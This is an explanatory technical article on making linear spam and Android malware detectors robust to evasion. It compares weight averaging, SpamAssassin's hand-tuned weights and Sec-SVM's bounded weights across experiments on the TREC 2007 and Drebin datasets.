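where the sum runs over k from 1 to n. E is 0 if a single feature has all the weight and 1 if all absolute weights are equal. In the three-word example, the original weights of 2.0, 0.4 and 0.4 give F(1) = 0.71, F(2) = 0.86 and F(3) = 1, so E is 0.43. After averaging it is 0.75.

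A longer journal version of the study, also from 2010, reports the full experiments on the TREC 2007 collection, which has 75,419 real emails from April to July 2007, two thirds of them spam. The filters were trained on the first 20,000 emails by date and tested on the next 20,000. They used the 20,000 words that best distinguished spam from legitimate mail in the training set. The base methods were the linear SVM and logistic regression, both of which fit all their weights jointly. The researchers averaged 5, 10 or 20 models. Each model used 30%, 50% or 80% of the features in the random subspace method, or a sample of 30%, 50% or 100% of the training set in bagging.

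They measured accuracy by the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, a looser standard than Drebin's 1%.

In the main simulated attack, the attacker had perfect knowledge, as described earlier, and could add or remove any word. In a second attack, many randomly chosen pairs of words were swapped in the attacker's ranking, as if the attacker had guessed it imperfectly. In a third, the ranking was completely random.

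### What happened to the word filters

Without an attack, all the word filters had average detection rates between 99.2% and 99.7%, and the averaged filters usually did slightly better than the single models. Averaging also raised evenness (E) slightly in most settings. E rose from 0.309 for the single logistic regression model to 0.346 for the best ensemble, and from 0.233 to 0.274 for the SVM.

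Bagging made both base methods more robust to the perfect-knowledge attack in every setting. Random subspaces made logistic regression slightly more robust with 10 or 20 models, but not with 5. They never made the SVM more robust, even in the settings where its weights became slightly more even.

The sampling may explain the failure with five models. If each model uses 30% of the words, the chance that all five leave out a given word is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Words left out of every model get a weight of exactly zero, which makes the weights less even. The evenness of logistic regression fell to 0.258 in this setting. With 20 models, the chance is below 0.1%, and evenness rose to 0.335.

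The attacker's knowledge affected detection far more than averaging did. When the attacker knew the weights, changing fewer than 20 words lowered the average detection rate of logistic regression, single or averaged, to 80%. It took more than 60 words with the partly scrambled ranking and more than 400 with the random one. A spammer could easily add 20 words to a message, so the averaged filters were still weak against an attacker who knew the weights.

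A later experiment on the same email collection also links even weights with robustness. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) treats training as a game between the filter and the attacker. The filters used 1,000 words and were trained on 1,000 emails. Two of them had more uniform weights than a standard SVM, and the attacker had to change more words to lower their scores significantly.

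### SpamAssassin and its hand-tuned weights

The 2010 study also tested SpamAssassin, a spam filter that adds up the weights of several hundred yes-or-no tests, such as whether an email contains a typical spam phrase or a malformed header. Its developers started with weights learned by a simple algorithm, then adjusted them by hand because they did not trust the learned weights to withstand spammers. The study could therefore compare averaging with human judgment.

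About half of the tests never fired on the TREC mail, which left 549. Nine of these report the output of a built-in text classifier and are far more informative than the rest, so a learning algorithm tends to put most of the weight on them. The table gives the evenness measure for single models and for averages of ten models, each trained on half the emails (bagging) or half the features (random subspaces).

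| Filter | Single model | Bagging | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.330 |
| Words, SVM | 0.233 | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| SpamAssassin tests, logistic regression | 0.200 | 0.196 | 0.256 |
| SpamAssassin tests, SVM | 0.147 | 0.154 | 0.314 |

On the SpamAssassin tests, random subspaces doubled the evenness of the SVM's weights, while bagging barely changed it. Every bagged model is trained on all nine dominant tests and relies on them again, so the average does too. A model trained on a random half of the features has only four or five of the nine on average, so it has to give more weight to other tests. Random subspaces also almost always improved robustness to the perfect-knowledge attack, while bagging barely affected it.

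The hand-tuned weights had an evenness of 0.601, higher than any learned set, and were much more robust to the perfect-knowledge attack than the single or bagged models. When the attacker could make many changes, random subspaces were as robust as the hand-tuned weights, and sometimes more so. Both approaches caught less unaltered spam than the single models, which caught 98.3% to 98.4% on average. The hand-tuned weights caught 97.4%. The most even SVM ensemble, with 20 models that each used 30% of the tests, had an evenness of 0.434 and caught 96.8%, missing nearly twice as much unaltered spam as the single SVM.

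This drawback is harder to justify if the attacker knows little. Against the partly scrambled ranking, the single models were about as robust as the hand-tuned weights, and against the random ranking they were more robust. An attacker who picks features at random will rarely choose the few with large weights. Under these weaker attacks, only random subspaces with the SVM gave a significant improvement.

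All these attacks took place in feature space, meaning they changed feature values rather than actual emails. This matters more when the features are SpamAssassin tests than when they are words. The nine dominant tests all depend on one text classifier, so a spammer who pads a message with good words may change several of them at once, but the simulation counts each as a separate change.

### Flatter weights without a limit

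Neither averaging nor reweighting keeps the largest weight below a chosen value. If half of the models in a random subspace ensemble can use a word, its average weight is half of what those models give it, so a weight of 2 becomes 1 and a weight of 10 becomes 5. In bagging, every model has the word, so if they all give it a weight near 10, the average is also near 10. Reweighting increases the penalty on a large weight, but the second run will still assign one if the word reduces the hinge loss by more than the added penalty. Globerson and Roweis's training has no fixed limit either, since it lowers a word's weight only to the extent that relying on the word would increase the loss under the assumed deletions.

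E summarises all the weights, so a high value doesn't rule out a single dangerously large one. In a filter with 20,000 words, where one weight is 100 and all the others are 1, E is about 0.995, yet changing the word with the large weight moves the score as much as changing 100 of the others.

After training, the filter's operator can find the largest weight and calculate the bound f(x) / M for any message. But the operator can influence that weight only indirectly, through the number of models, the size of the subsets or the strength of the rescaling, and the weight may rise again when the filter retrains on new mail.

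## How does Sec-SVM bound its weights?

Sec-SVM fixes a limit for every weight before training starts. Demontis and colleagues took the standard SVM that Drebin uses and added one condition. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

½ w·w + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x))

subject to

l_k ≤ w_k ≤ u_k for every feature k

where l_k and u_k are the lower and upper bounds on the weight of feature k. The bias has no bounds, since an attacker can't change it. With two features, the permitted pairs of weights form a rectangle, and with more features a box, so mathematicians call this a box constraint. If the box is so large that no weight reaches its edge, the result is the standard SVM.

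The problem stays convex. Any weighted average of two detectors that satisfy the bounds also satisfies them, and its objective is no higher than the same weighted average of their objectives. So if no small change to w and b within the bounds lowers the objective, no large one does either, and training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

Some ways of evening out weights lack this property. Requiring every weight to be exactly 0.5 or −0.5 would make the weights perfectly even, but the average of 0.5 and −0.5 is 0, which is not an allowed weight. Training would then have to search through combinations of signs, of which there are 2^10,000 for 10,000 features.

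### A limit instead of a penalty

Demontis, Russu and colleagues had penalised the largest weight directly. Their infinity-norm SVM minimises

M + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x))

where M is again the largest absolute weight. This is a linear program, a type of problem for which fast standard software exists. The software treats M as one more unknown and requires every weight to lie between −M and M.

The infinity-norm SVM therefore also has a box, but training determines its size. A larger M improves the objective whenever each extra unit lowers the total hinge loss by more than 1/C. Because that total includes every training app, a larger training set can lead to larger weights at the same C. In Sec-SVM, no weight can exceed its bound, however much that would reduce the loss, so the operator knows the largest possible weight in advance.

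Sec-SVM also keeps the l2 regularizer, which pulls weakly supported weights towards zero, whereas in the infinity-norm SVM they can grow to M without extra penalty. Its bounds can differ between features and between positive and negative weights.

### Training step by step

Before training, Demontis and colleagues cut more than a million features to 10,000. They kept those whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps. They then trained Sec-SVM by stochastic gradient descent, a method that repeatedly uses a small random sample of the training data to estimate which direction lowers the objective, and moves the weights that way. Training starts from random weights inside the box and repeats these steps:

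1. Draw a random sample of apps and compute their scores. Set g to −y for each app with y f(x) below 1, and to 0 for the others.
2. Compute the subgradient, which is w + C Σ g x for the weights and C Σ g for the bias. Both sums run over the sample.
3. Choose a step size η.
4. Subtract η times the subgradient from the weights.
5. Clip the weights: lower any weight above its upper bound to that bound, and raise any weight below its lower bound to that bound.
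6. Subtract η times the subgradient from the bias, without clipping.
7. Recalculate the objective, and stop if it has changed by less than a small constant ε.

Training uses a subgradient because the hinge loss has a corner at y f(x) = 1, where its slope is undefined. Sec-SVM adds only the clipping step to ordinary SVM training by this method. Clipping takes two comparisons per weight, and because each bound applies to a single weight, it gives the nearest point in the box.

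The step size is the product of 0.5, a decay term 2^(−0.01t) / √n, and a multiplier between 10 and 70, where t is the step number and n is the number of training apps. The decay term halves every 100 steps. A line search chooses the multiplier at each step by trying several values. With 30,000 training apps, the first steps have sizes between about 0.03 and 0.2.

The published formula replaces the sum over all the training apps with a sum over a sample but does not scale it up, so a small sample gives the regularizer more influence than it has in the objective. The group's later software, which Herzog and colleagues used, avoids this problem because every step covers all the training apps. The stopping rule can also affect the result. Since the steps shrink anyway, a small change in the objective does not prove that training has reached the minimum. Herzog and colleagues set ε to 0.0001 and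 allowed at most 10,000 steps.

### One update on three weights

Take an invented detector with three features, bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, a bias of −0.2, C = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The weights are 0.45 for permission to send text messages, 0.30 for the call that reads the identity number and −0.48 for vibration. The sample has three apps:

- A malicious app with the permission and the call scores 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.2 = 0.55.
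- A malicious app with only the permission scores 0.25.
- A benign app with the call and vibration scores 0.30 − 0.48 − 0.2 = −0.38.

The detector classifies all three apps correctly, but every score is less than 1 away from zero, so all three have a positive loss. The value of g is −1 for the two malicious apps and +1 for the benign one. For the permission, the subgradient is 0.45 − 1 − 1 = −1.55. For the call, the malicious and benign terms cancel, leaving 0.30. For vibration it is −0.48 + 1 = 0.52, and for the bias it is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

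| | Before | Subgradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | 0.45 | −1.55 | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| Call that reads the identity number | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Vibration | −0.48 | 0.52 | −0.532 | −0.5 |
| Bias | −0.2 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 (no bounds) |

The total hinge loss of the three apps falls from 1.82 to 1.60. Without clipping it would have fallen to about 1.36.

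The two malicious apps still score below 1, so later steps will raise the permission's weight again, and clipping will undo the increase each time. If these apps had other features, the same steps would also raise the weights of those features, and clipping would not limit them until they reached 0.5. In this way, training spreads the weight across features. Clipping a standard SVM's weights once after training would not spread the weight, because the other weights could no longer increase to make up for the loss.

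### What tight bounds do to the weights

As noted for the spam filters, each weight in a standard SVM is a sum over the training items, where α is an item's influence. In Sec-SVM, the bounds clip each sum:

w_k = Σ y α x_k, clipped to the range from l_k to u_k

An app with y f(x) above 1 has an α of 0, and an app with y f(x) below 1 has an α of C. Suppose C is 1 and a certain feature appears in three malicious apps and one benign app with y f(x) below 1. If no other app with that feature has any influence, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, and a bound of 0.5 cuts the weight from 2 to 0.5. One such malicious app would be enough to reach the bound if no benign app offset it. Tight bounds also leave more apps with y f(x) below 1, so more apps have influence and the sums for other features grow.

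As the bounds tighten, more and more weights therefore end up exactly at a limit, and few are zero. Demontis and colleagues found that their trained detector gave almost all features about the same absolute weight. In the extreme case, where every weight is at a limit, the detector only counts:

f(x) = u · P − |l| · N + b

Here P is the number of features in the app that point to malware, and N is the number that point to a benign app. If u is 0.5, l is −0.1 and b is −1, an app with six malicious and twelve benign features scores 3 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.8. Strong and weak evidence of malware now count the same, which may reduce accuracy. The detector also has to store a weight for nearly every feature.

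### Choosing the bounds

Clean data alone give little reason to tighten the bounds, since looser bounds always allow a training loss at least as low. Demontis and colleagues therefore included simulated attacks when they chose the bounds. For each candidate pair, they calculated

A + 0.01 · S

where A is the detection rate at 1% false positives on unaltered apps. S is the average detection rate under a perfect-knowledge attack that can add and remove features, taken over a range of limits on the number of changes.

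They gave all features the same two bounds and tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the upper bound and −1, −0.5 and −0.1 for the lower. They tested the nine pairs with five-fold cross-validation, which took 45 training runs. For each pair, they trained on four fifths of the training apps and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test set. They left C at 1 because changing it made little difference to accuracy, except that high values caused overfitting.

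With a factor of 0.01, robustness has very little effect on which bounds are chosen. Suppose one pair of bounds catches 95% of unaltered malware and an average of 40% under attack, and a tighter pair catches 94% and 80%. The first pair scores 0.95 + 0.004 = 0.954 and the second 0.94 + 0.008 = 0.948, so the first is chosen even though it catches half as much malware under attack. Even a rise in S from 0 to 100% would not offset a loss of more than one percentage point of clean detection. Demontis and colleagues chose the small factor to avoid an unnecessary loss of accuracy on unaltered apps. An operator who expects frequent attacks might well want a larger one.

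The chosen upper bound was larger in absolute value than the lower bound. Since the largest absolute weight averaged 0.5, the usual pair was probably 0.5 and −0.1. With those bounds, removing a malicious feature can lower the score by up to 0.5, while adding a benign one can lower it by at most 0.1. This fits the simulated attack, which tended to remove features from malware against Sec-SVM and add them against the standard SVM. The choice of bounds also depends on the attack that S simulates. That attack changes every feature independently, so the procedure does not account for edits that change several features at once.

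Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) chose the bound without simulating attacks. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, they built their own version of Sec-SVM to test an attack on real apps. They started with a bound equal to the largest weight learned without a bound, then lowered it until the weights were about as even as those Demontis and colleagues had reported, accepting a loss of up to 2% in AUC. AUC, or area under the curve, is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates. The paper's main text gives the final bound as 0.25, but its appendix gives 0.2.

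A small loss in AUC can accompany a large loss in detection at the low false-positive rates that matter. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range, so a detector that caught nothing at those rates would lose at most one percentage point of AUC there. In tests by Pierazzi and colleagues, the standard SVM detected 5,330 of 5,952 unaltered malicious apps (90%), while Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 (69%). The bounds may not explain the whole difference. Pierazzi and colleagues trained Sec-SVM as a single-layer neural network, clipping the weights at each step, and attribute part of its weaker performance to training that converged less well than the standard SVM's.

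Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, chose the weight bound and C using only the detection rate on unaltered apps at 1% false positives. They tried symmetric bounds of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 with five values of C, in ten-fold cross-validation. When several settings had detection rates within 1% of each other, they took the most strongly regularized one, expecting it to be more robust. This usually led to a bound of 0.25 with C = 1, both on the Drebin dataset and on apps from 2014 to 2016. Their rule gives up at most about one percentage point of clean detection and needs no attack simulation, but it doesn't measure how much robustness the operator gets in return.

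Herzog and colleagues used bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 on more recent apps. They also tried bounds from 0.125 to a much looser 8, and none improved F1 on unaltered apps by more than 0.001. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

### Different bounds for different features

In the objective, each feature's weight has its own lower bound l_k and upper bound u_k because some features are harder to change than others, or easier to add than to remove. Permissions, for example, could have a high upper bound but would still need a lower bound close to zero.

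Demontis and colleagues nevertheless used uniform bounds, because it is hard to know which features resist manipulation. Their simplified rule that attackers can't remove anything from the manifest has exceptions. The manifest lists the names of an app's components, and DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises app code, renames some of these automatically. If an operator allows a weight of 2 on such a name and an attacker changes the name, the score falls four times as much as it would under a uniform bound of 0.5. Separate bounds also take more work to choose. With three candidates for each bound, one uniform pair of upper and lower bounds gives nine combinations, but separate pairs for Drebin's eight feature sets would give 3^16, or about 43 million.

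An operator can use the difference between adding and removing features without ranking them by difficulty. Herzog and colleagues trained a detector called Drebin+ with Sec-SVM's training method and bounds of 0 and 2 for every feature. No weight can be negative, so adding features cannot lower the score, but benign features no longer count in an app's favour. Later researchers have also set each feature's bounds according to how much it drifts over time.

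## How much robustness did bounded weights buy on Drebin?

In the original Sec-SVM experiment, an attacker who knew the weights had to change fifteen features of each malicious app to bring the detection rate down to 60%, compared with two for the standard SVM that Drebin uses. Sec-SVM caught only slightly less unaltered malware than the standard SVM. Still, Demontis and colleagues conceded that its performance against well-informed attackers might be unsatisfying.

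### The data and the four detectors

The experiment used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from the Drebin dataset, which dates from 2010 to 2012. The labels came from VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. The experiment therefore left out apps flagged by one to four scanners, which are probably the hardest to classify.

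Demontis and colleagues ran the experiment ten times and averaged the results. In each run they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half and gave the other half to the simulated attacker. The remaining 66,944 apps formed the test set. About 4.4% of the apps are malicious, so each training set contained roughly 1,330 malicious apps and each test set roughly 2,960. They drew the apps without regard to date, so the experiment did not test how well the detectors work on malware newer than their training data.

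Of the 10,000 features they kept, 3,010 came from the manifest and 6,990 from the code. Most were network addresses (3,777), suspicious calls (3,029) or names of app components (2,542), and only 152 were requested permissions. They compared four detectors, all with C set to 1:

- The standard SVM.
- An averaged SVM, which combines bagging and random subspaces from the work on spam. It averages 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features.
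- Sec-SVM, with the same pair of bounds for every feature.
- A manifest-only Sec-SVM, which uses 10,000 manifest features and nothing from the code. Component names make up 8,904 of them.

The manifest-only version tested whether using only the manifest makes a detector harder to fool with malware that imitates benign apps. It might, because the simulated attackers can't remove anything from the manifest.

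The comparison favours Sec-SVM because its bounds were the only settings chosen with the help of simulated attacks. The advantage was probably small, though, because robustness had little influence on that choice.

### Detection without an attack

The averaged SVM did best on unaltered apps, with a detection rate above 96% at 1% false positives. The standard SVM came next, and Sec-SVM was only slightly worse. The manifest-only version caught significantly less malware. Demontis and colleagues show these results as curves and give a number only for the averaged SVM.

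Evening out the weights to some extent therefore did not hurt performance here. Similarly, the averaged spam filters usually did slightly better than single ones on ordinary mail. The small loss appeared only with Sec-SVM, whose weights were more even than those of the averaged SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues later saw a much larger loss with their own version of Sec-SVM on newer apps.

The weak result of the manifest-only version is not surprising, because nearly nine tenths of its features were component names, which developers can choose freely. Such a name can identify further copies of a known malware family but is probably little help in detecting a new family.

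### Two changes against fifteen

After the perfect-knowledge attack made two changes per app, the standard SVM caught only 60% of the malware. In a test set with about 2,960 malicious apps, it would miss nearly 1,200. Sec-SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after fifteen changes.

Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, and Demontis (2018) repeats the description in a doctoral thesis, *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*. The actual ratio is 7.5. Neither figure is precise, because the standard SVM's count is so small. The ratio would have been 5 if the standard SVM had needed three changes, and 15 if it had needed only one.

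Most of the difference comes from the largest absolute weights, which are about 2.5 in the standard SVM, 1 in the averaged SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. To lower the score by 5, an attacker therefore needs at least two feature changes against the standard SVM, five against the averaged SVM and ten against Sec-SVM.

By this calculation, Sec-SVM should require five times as many changes as the standard SVM, which is less than the 7.5 times found in the experiment. The calculation assumes that every change uses a weight of the maximum size, which is less accurate for Sec-SVM. Many of the standard SVM's large weights are negative and belong to features that hardly any malware has, so the attacker can add these features to almost any app. In Sec-SVM, the largest weights are positive, and the attacker can exploit one only if the app contains the feature and the feature comes from the code. Once no such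 features are left, the attacker has to add features with much smaller weights.

It therefore matters whether the attacker can remove features, and Demontis and colleagues don't specify in their discussion which attacker needed the two and fifteen changes. Suppose Sec-SVM keeps its weights between −0.1 and 0.5, and a malicious app scores 1.9 and has three removable code features, each with a weight of 0.5. Removing all three lowers the score to 0.4, and adding five features at −0.1 each lowers it to −0.1, so the attacker evades detection with eight changes. An attacker who can only add features needs twenty. When Melis and colleagues repeated the test on the same dataset with additions only, evading Sec-SVM took more than 20 changes on average, although they usually chose symmetric bounds of 0.25.

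All these counts are of edits to a row of zeros and ones. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by several of the same researchers, notes that later work questioned whether attacks that never produce a working app matter in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues argue more specifically that counting changed features overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM.

### Why the attack on Sec-SVM removes features

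Demontis and colleagues also calculated the probability that the perfect-knowledge attack would change each feature of a malicious app, averaged over different limits on the number of changes. This probability depends on the feature's place in the ranking and on how common it is in malware. If a share p of malware has the feature, the attacker can remove it from those apps or add it to the remaining 1 − p.

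The table shows some of the features that the attack changed most often.

| Feature | Share of malware that has it | Change | Standard SVM | Averaged SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call that reads the text of a message for display | 2.4% | Add | 90% | 4% | under 0.03% |
| Permission to use stored account credentials | 0.05% | Add | 66% | 68% | under 0.03% |
| Touchscreen as required hardware | 0.6% | Add | 64% | 42% | under 0.03% |
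| Call that reads the mobile network operator | 46% | Remove | 36% | 43% | 40% |
| Call that reads extra details about the network connection | 25% | Remove | 19% | 13% | 10% |
| General call for access to system services | 93% | Remove | under 4% | under 0.2% | 11% |

For the standard SVM and the averaged SVM, the five most frequently changed features were all additions. For Sec-SVM, they were all removals.

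The standard SVM gave large negative weights to some features that are very rare in malware. One was the call that reads the text of a message for display. It got this weight because it helped separate malicious from harmless apps in training, though it may seem an odd sign of a harmless app. Over 97% of malicious apps don't have the call, so attackers can add it to nearly all of them to lower their malware scores.

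Sec-SVM's bounds rule out such large negative weights. Because the upper bound was larger in absolute value than the lower bound, features typical of malware come first in the attacker's ranking, and the attacker looks for some of these to remove before adding any features.

Demontis and colleagues explain that the attack on Sec-SVM mainly changes features that are common in malware, because almost all features have about the same absolute weight. Frequency is not the only factor, however. The general call for access to system services occurs in 93% of malware, twice as often as the call that reads the network operator, but the attack removed it much less often. On average, it had about half the weight of the network operator call, presumably because benign apps use it a lot too.

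The shares of total weight also show how much the bounds evened out the detector's weights. If all 10,000 absolute weights were equal, each feature would hold 0.01% of the total. The feature that the attack changed most often held 25 times that share (0.25%) in the standard SVM and four times that share (0.04%) in Sec-SVM.

This shift towards removals may add more robustness than the count of changes shows, because removals are more likely to break the app. Two easy additions are often enough to evade the standard SVM, whereas an attacker facing Sec-SVM has to choose between risky removals and a larger number of additions.

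### Attackers who have to estimate the weights

In the limited-knowledge attack, the attacker trained a substitute detector on the other 30,000 apps. Sec-SVM's detection rate again fell more slowly than that of the other detectors as the number of changes grew. The mimicry attack, which used rougher estimates of the weights, was less effective than the perfect-knowledge attack, and Sec-SVM's advantage was also less pronounced under it. Demontis and colleagues present these results as curves and don't single out any number of changes, although they do for perfect knowledge.

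The smaller advantage under mimicry fits the results for spam filters. An attacker who ranks features poorly wastes many changes on ones that matter little to the detector, so capping the weights hinders that attacker less.

The limited-knowledge attacker had an unusually good basis for guessing the detector's weights, because the attacker's apps and the training apps came from the same random draw, were equal in number and were labelled by the same rule. A real attacker's apps would probably differ more from the training apps, making the substitute's weights less accurate.

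Demontis and colleagues suggest limiting what attackers can learn by retraining the detector often and collecting training data from more varied sources. These measures should help a standard SVM more than Sec-SVM, because attackers of Sec-SVM mainly need to know which features point to malware and which to benign apps. Retraining is unlikely to switch many features from one class to the other.

### A test with a commercial obfuscator

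Malware authors can also disguise an app without knowing anything about the detector. Demontis and colleagues tested this with DexGuard, which developers of legitimate apps use to protect their code. They applied seven combinations of its techniques to about 1,500 malicious apps from a separate collection, which they call Contagio, producing about 10,500 disguised apps. The detectors were trained on the Drebin dataset, as before.

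Each technique affects a different part of what Drebin records:

| Technique | What the tool changes | Effect on Drebin's features |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | The developer's own names for classes, methods and some components | Very small, because the names of system calls stay the same |
| String encryption | Text stored in the code | Removes many network addresses |
| Reflection | Replaces direct calls with indirect ones | Small, because the names of the calls remain readable |
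| Class encryption | Most of the app's own code | Hides many restricted and suspicious calls |

The other three variants combined these techniques. Class encryption reduced detection the most, but no variant lowered the detection rate at 1% false positives below 90%. Sec-SVM did about as well as the averaged SVM, while the standard SVM and the manifest-only version typically detected less malware.

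Such large changes to the code did little harm because the tool leaves the manifest almost intact. Android needs the manifest to run the app, and 3,010 of the 10,000 features came from it. The tool also works without access to the weights, so it hides features that count against the app together with features that count in its favour, whereas a targeted attack only makes changes that lower the score.

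Bounded weights gave some protection here even though nobody was targeting the largest weights. A detector that relies on many features can still work after losing a few of them, whatever the cause. But the manifest-only version, which used the features that the tool barely touches, still did worse than Sec-SVM with code features, probably because it was already weaker on undisguised apps.

The test may have been somewhat easy because some of the Contagio apps also belong to the Drebin dataset. A detector may therefore have been trained on the original version of an app, and the disguised version would still have nearly the same manifest.

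### What bounded weights can't repair

Stronger forms of disguise can hide nearly everything from Drebin. A packer, for instance, encrypts an app's code and loads it only while the app runs, so a detector that reads the files without running them has few features to add up. Demontis and colleagues left such techniques out of the experiment, reasoning that heavy disguise leaves traces of its own, such as calls that load code at runtime, and that a defender can respond by running the app and observing its behaviour. They describe Sec-SVM as "clearly not bulletproof", and it offers no protection against this kind of disguise.

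The mimicry attack exposed a second limit. After many changes, the altered malware closely resembled benign apps, even though the attacker had removed nothing from the manifest. If a malicious app and a benign app have the same row of zeros and ones, every detector gives them the same score, whatever its weights and whether or not it is linear. It therefore either misses the malicious app or flags the benign one.

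The same reasoning applies to whole collections. If each possible row is exactly as common among altered malware as among benign apps, any detector flags the same share of both groups. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate then catches 1% of the altered malware.

Demontis and colleagues compared the average share of features present in each of Drebin's eight feature sets and found that the attack made these shares very similar for altered malware and benign apps. This does not show that the two groups are indistinguishable. They could request the same number of permissions on average but different ones, so a detector might still tell them apart. The perfect-knowledge attack left malware less similar to benign apps, since it changes the features that matter most to one particular detector rather than those that best distinguish the two groups.

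Demontis and colleagues concluded that the weakness lies in the choice of features and that designers should look for ones that are harder to manipulate. Herzog and colleagues later kept the strings that Drebin extracts and the existing types of detector, and changed only how they represented those strings to the detector.

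## Does evenness predict robustness, and what does it cost in sparsity?

Demontis and colleagues point out that in the Drebin experiment, Sec-SVM had more even weights than the averaged SVM and was also harder to evade. If evenness were a reliable guide, an operator could pick the most robust of several detectors by looking at their weights, without simulating any attacks. Detectors with even weights need more storage, though, because few of their weights are zero.

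Demontis, Russu and colleagues measured both properties when they compared regularizers on spam and malicious PDF files. Demontis's doctoral thesis gives the details.

### Two measures

The evenness measure from the 2010 spam study was based on a curve. The newer measure is simpler:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d · M)

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, d the number of features and M the largest absolute weight. E is therefore the average absolute weight divided by the largest one. It is 1 if all absolute weights are equal and 1/d if only one weight is nonzero. The sparsity measure S is the share of weights that are exactly zero.

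| Weights | ‖w‖₁ | M | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.4, −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.0, −0.4, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 / (4 × 2.0) = 0.3 | 0.5 |

Doubling every weight changes neither evenness E nor sparsity S. The two measures also limit each other. If a share S of the weights is zero and the others are at most M in absolute value, then ‖w‖₁ is at most (1 − S) · d · M, so E can't exceed 1 − S. For example, a detector with 90% zero weights has an evenness of at most 0.1.

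The new measure is much more sensitive to a single large weight. The filter with 20,000 words, one weight of 100 and all others of 1 has an evenness of about 0.995 on the older measure but about 0.01 on the new one. Neither number is right for every message. The low value fits a message that scores 50, which gets through after one change, but a message that scores 150 needs 52 changes because the attacker can use the large weight only once.

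E also depends on features with zero weight, which don't affect a detector's output. Removing the two zero weights from the second detector in the table would raise its evenness from 0.3 to 0.6 without changing how it scores any item. E is therefore suitable only for comparing detectors given the same features, and even then zero weights lower it, although an attacker can't exploit them.

### The octagonal SVM

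The study compared five SVMs that differed only in their regularizer. Three used the l2, l1 and l-infinity norms. The fourth used the elastic net, an established mixture of l1 and l2. The fifth was new and mixed l1 with l-infinity. It minimises

(1 − ρ) · ‖w‖₁ + ρ · M + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x))

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Values near 0 favour zero weights and values near 1 favour even ones. Like the infinity-norm SVM, this is a linear program. With two features, all pairs of weights that have the same penalty form an octagon, hence the name octagonal SVM.

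If ρ is 0.7 and one weight is larger than the others, raising that weight by one unit adds 1 to the penalty, while raising any other adds only 0.3. A feature keeps a weight of zero unless using it lowers the loss term by more than 0.3 per unit of weight. If it does, its weight can grow at the same penalty of 0.3 per unit until it reaches M. Training therefore tends to produce weights that are either zero or close to ±M.

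### Tests on spam and PDF files

For each of the two tests, the researchers randomly drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious items, trained on half and tested on the other half, and repeated this five times. The spam filter used the 200 most informative words from the first 5,000 emails of the TREC 2007 collection, and the simulated spammer could add or remove any word. The PDF detector counted 114 keywords, each standing for an action by an object in the file, such as opening another document stored inside it. The simulated attacker could only increase these counts, because removing a keyword can break the file.

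Cross-validation chose the settings of each SVM by maximising

AUC + αE + βS

so the choice rewarded evenness and zero weights as well as detection. On PDFs both α and β were 0.1, and an extra zero weight could fully make up for a loss of evenness. On spam α was 0.2, which favoured evenness.

| Regularizer | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
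| l2 (standard SVM) | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| l-infinity | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| l1 | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Elastic net | 55% | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

The infinity-norm SVM was the most robust on both datasets as the number of changed features grew. Demontis measured detection over false-positive rates up to 10% and had expected this result from the dual-norm argument.

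The octagonal SVM lost some of that robustness but set some weights to zero. On PDFs it used only about 35 of the 114 keywords. Its evenness of 29% was close to the 31% maximum possible with so many zeros, so nearly all the remaining weights were about the same size. The l1 SVM used about 10 keywords, with very uneven weights. On spam the octagonal SVM still used about 176 of the 200 words, probably because the larger α favoured evenness. Because so few weights were zero, its robustness on spam is only weak evidence that a detector can be both sparse and hard to evade.

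### Where the measure got the order wrong

On PDFs, the octagonal SVM was harder to evade than the standard SVM, even though its evenness was lower (29% versus 47%). Demontis attributes this to the attack, which could only increase counts, whereas evenness (E) is calculated from all weights alike.

Two invented detectors show how this can happen. One has weights of 2.0, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.4, and an evenness of about 0.38. The other has weights of 1.0, 1.0, −1.0 and −0.8, and an evenness of 0.95. If a malicious item scores 0.7 on both, an attacker who can only add yes-or-no features must add two to evade the first detector but only one to evade the second. The first detector is uneven mainly because of its weight of 2.0, which this attacker can't exploit because adding a feature with a positive weight raises the score.

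Zero weights may have contributed too. If E were computed over only the nonzero weights, the octagonal SVM's evenness on PDFs would be about 94%, twice that of the standard SVM. E also doesn't account for how far an attacker can raise each count.

Demontis recommends separate measures for different kinds of manipulation but considers the problem negligible here, since E still helped to balance robustness against the number of zero weights during training. But an operator who used E to choose between the two finished detectors would have chosen the weaker one. For attacks that add features, a more relevant number is the malicious item's score divided by the size of the most negative weight.

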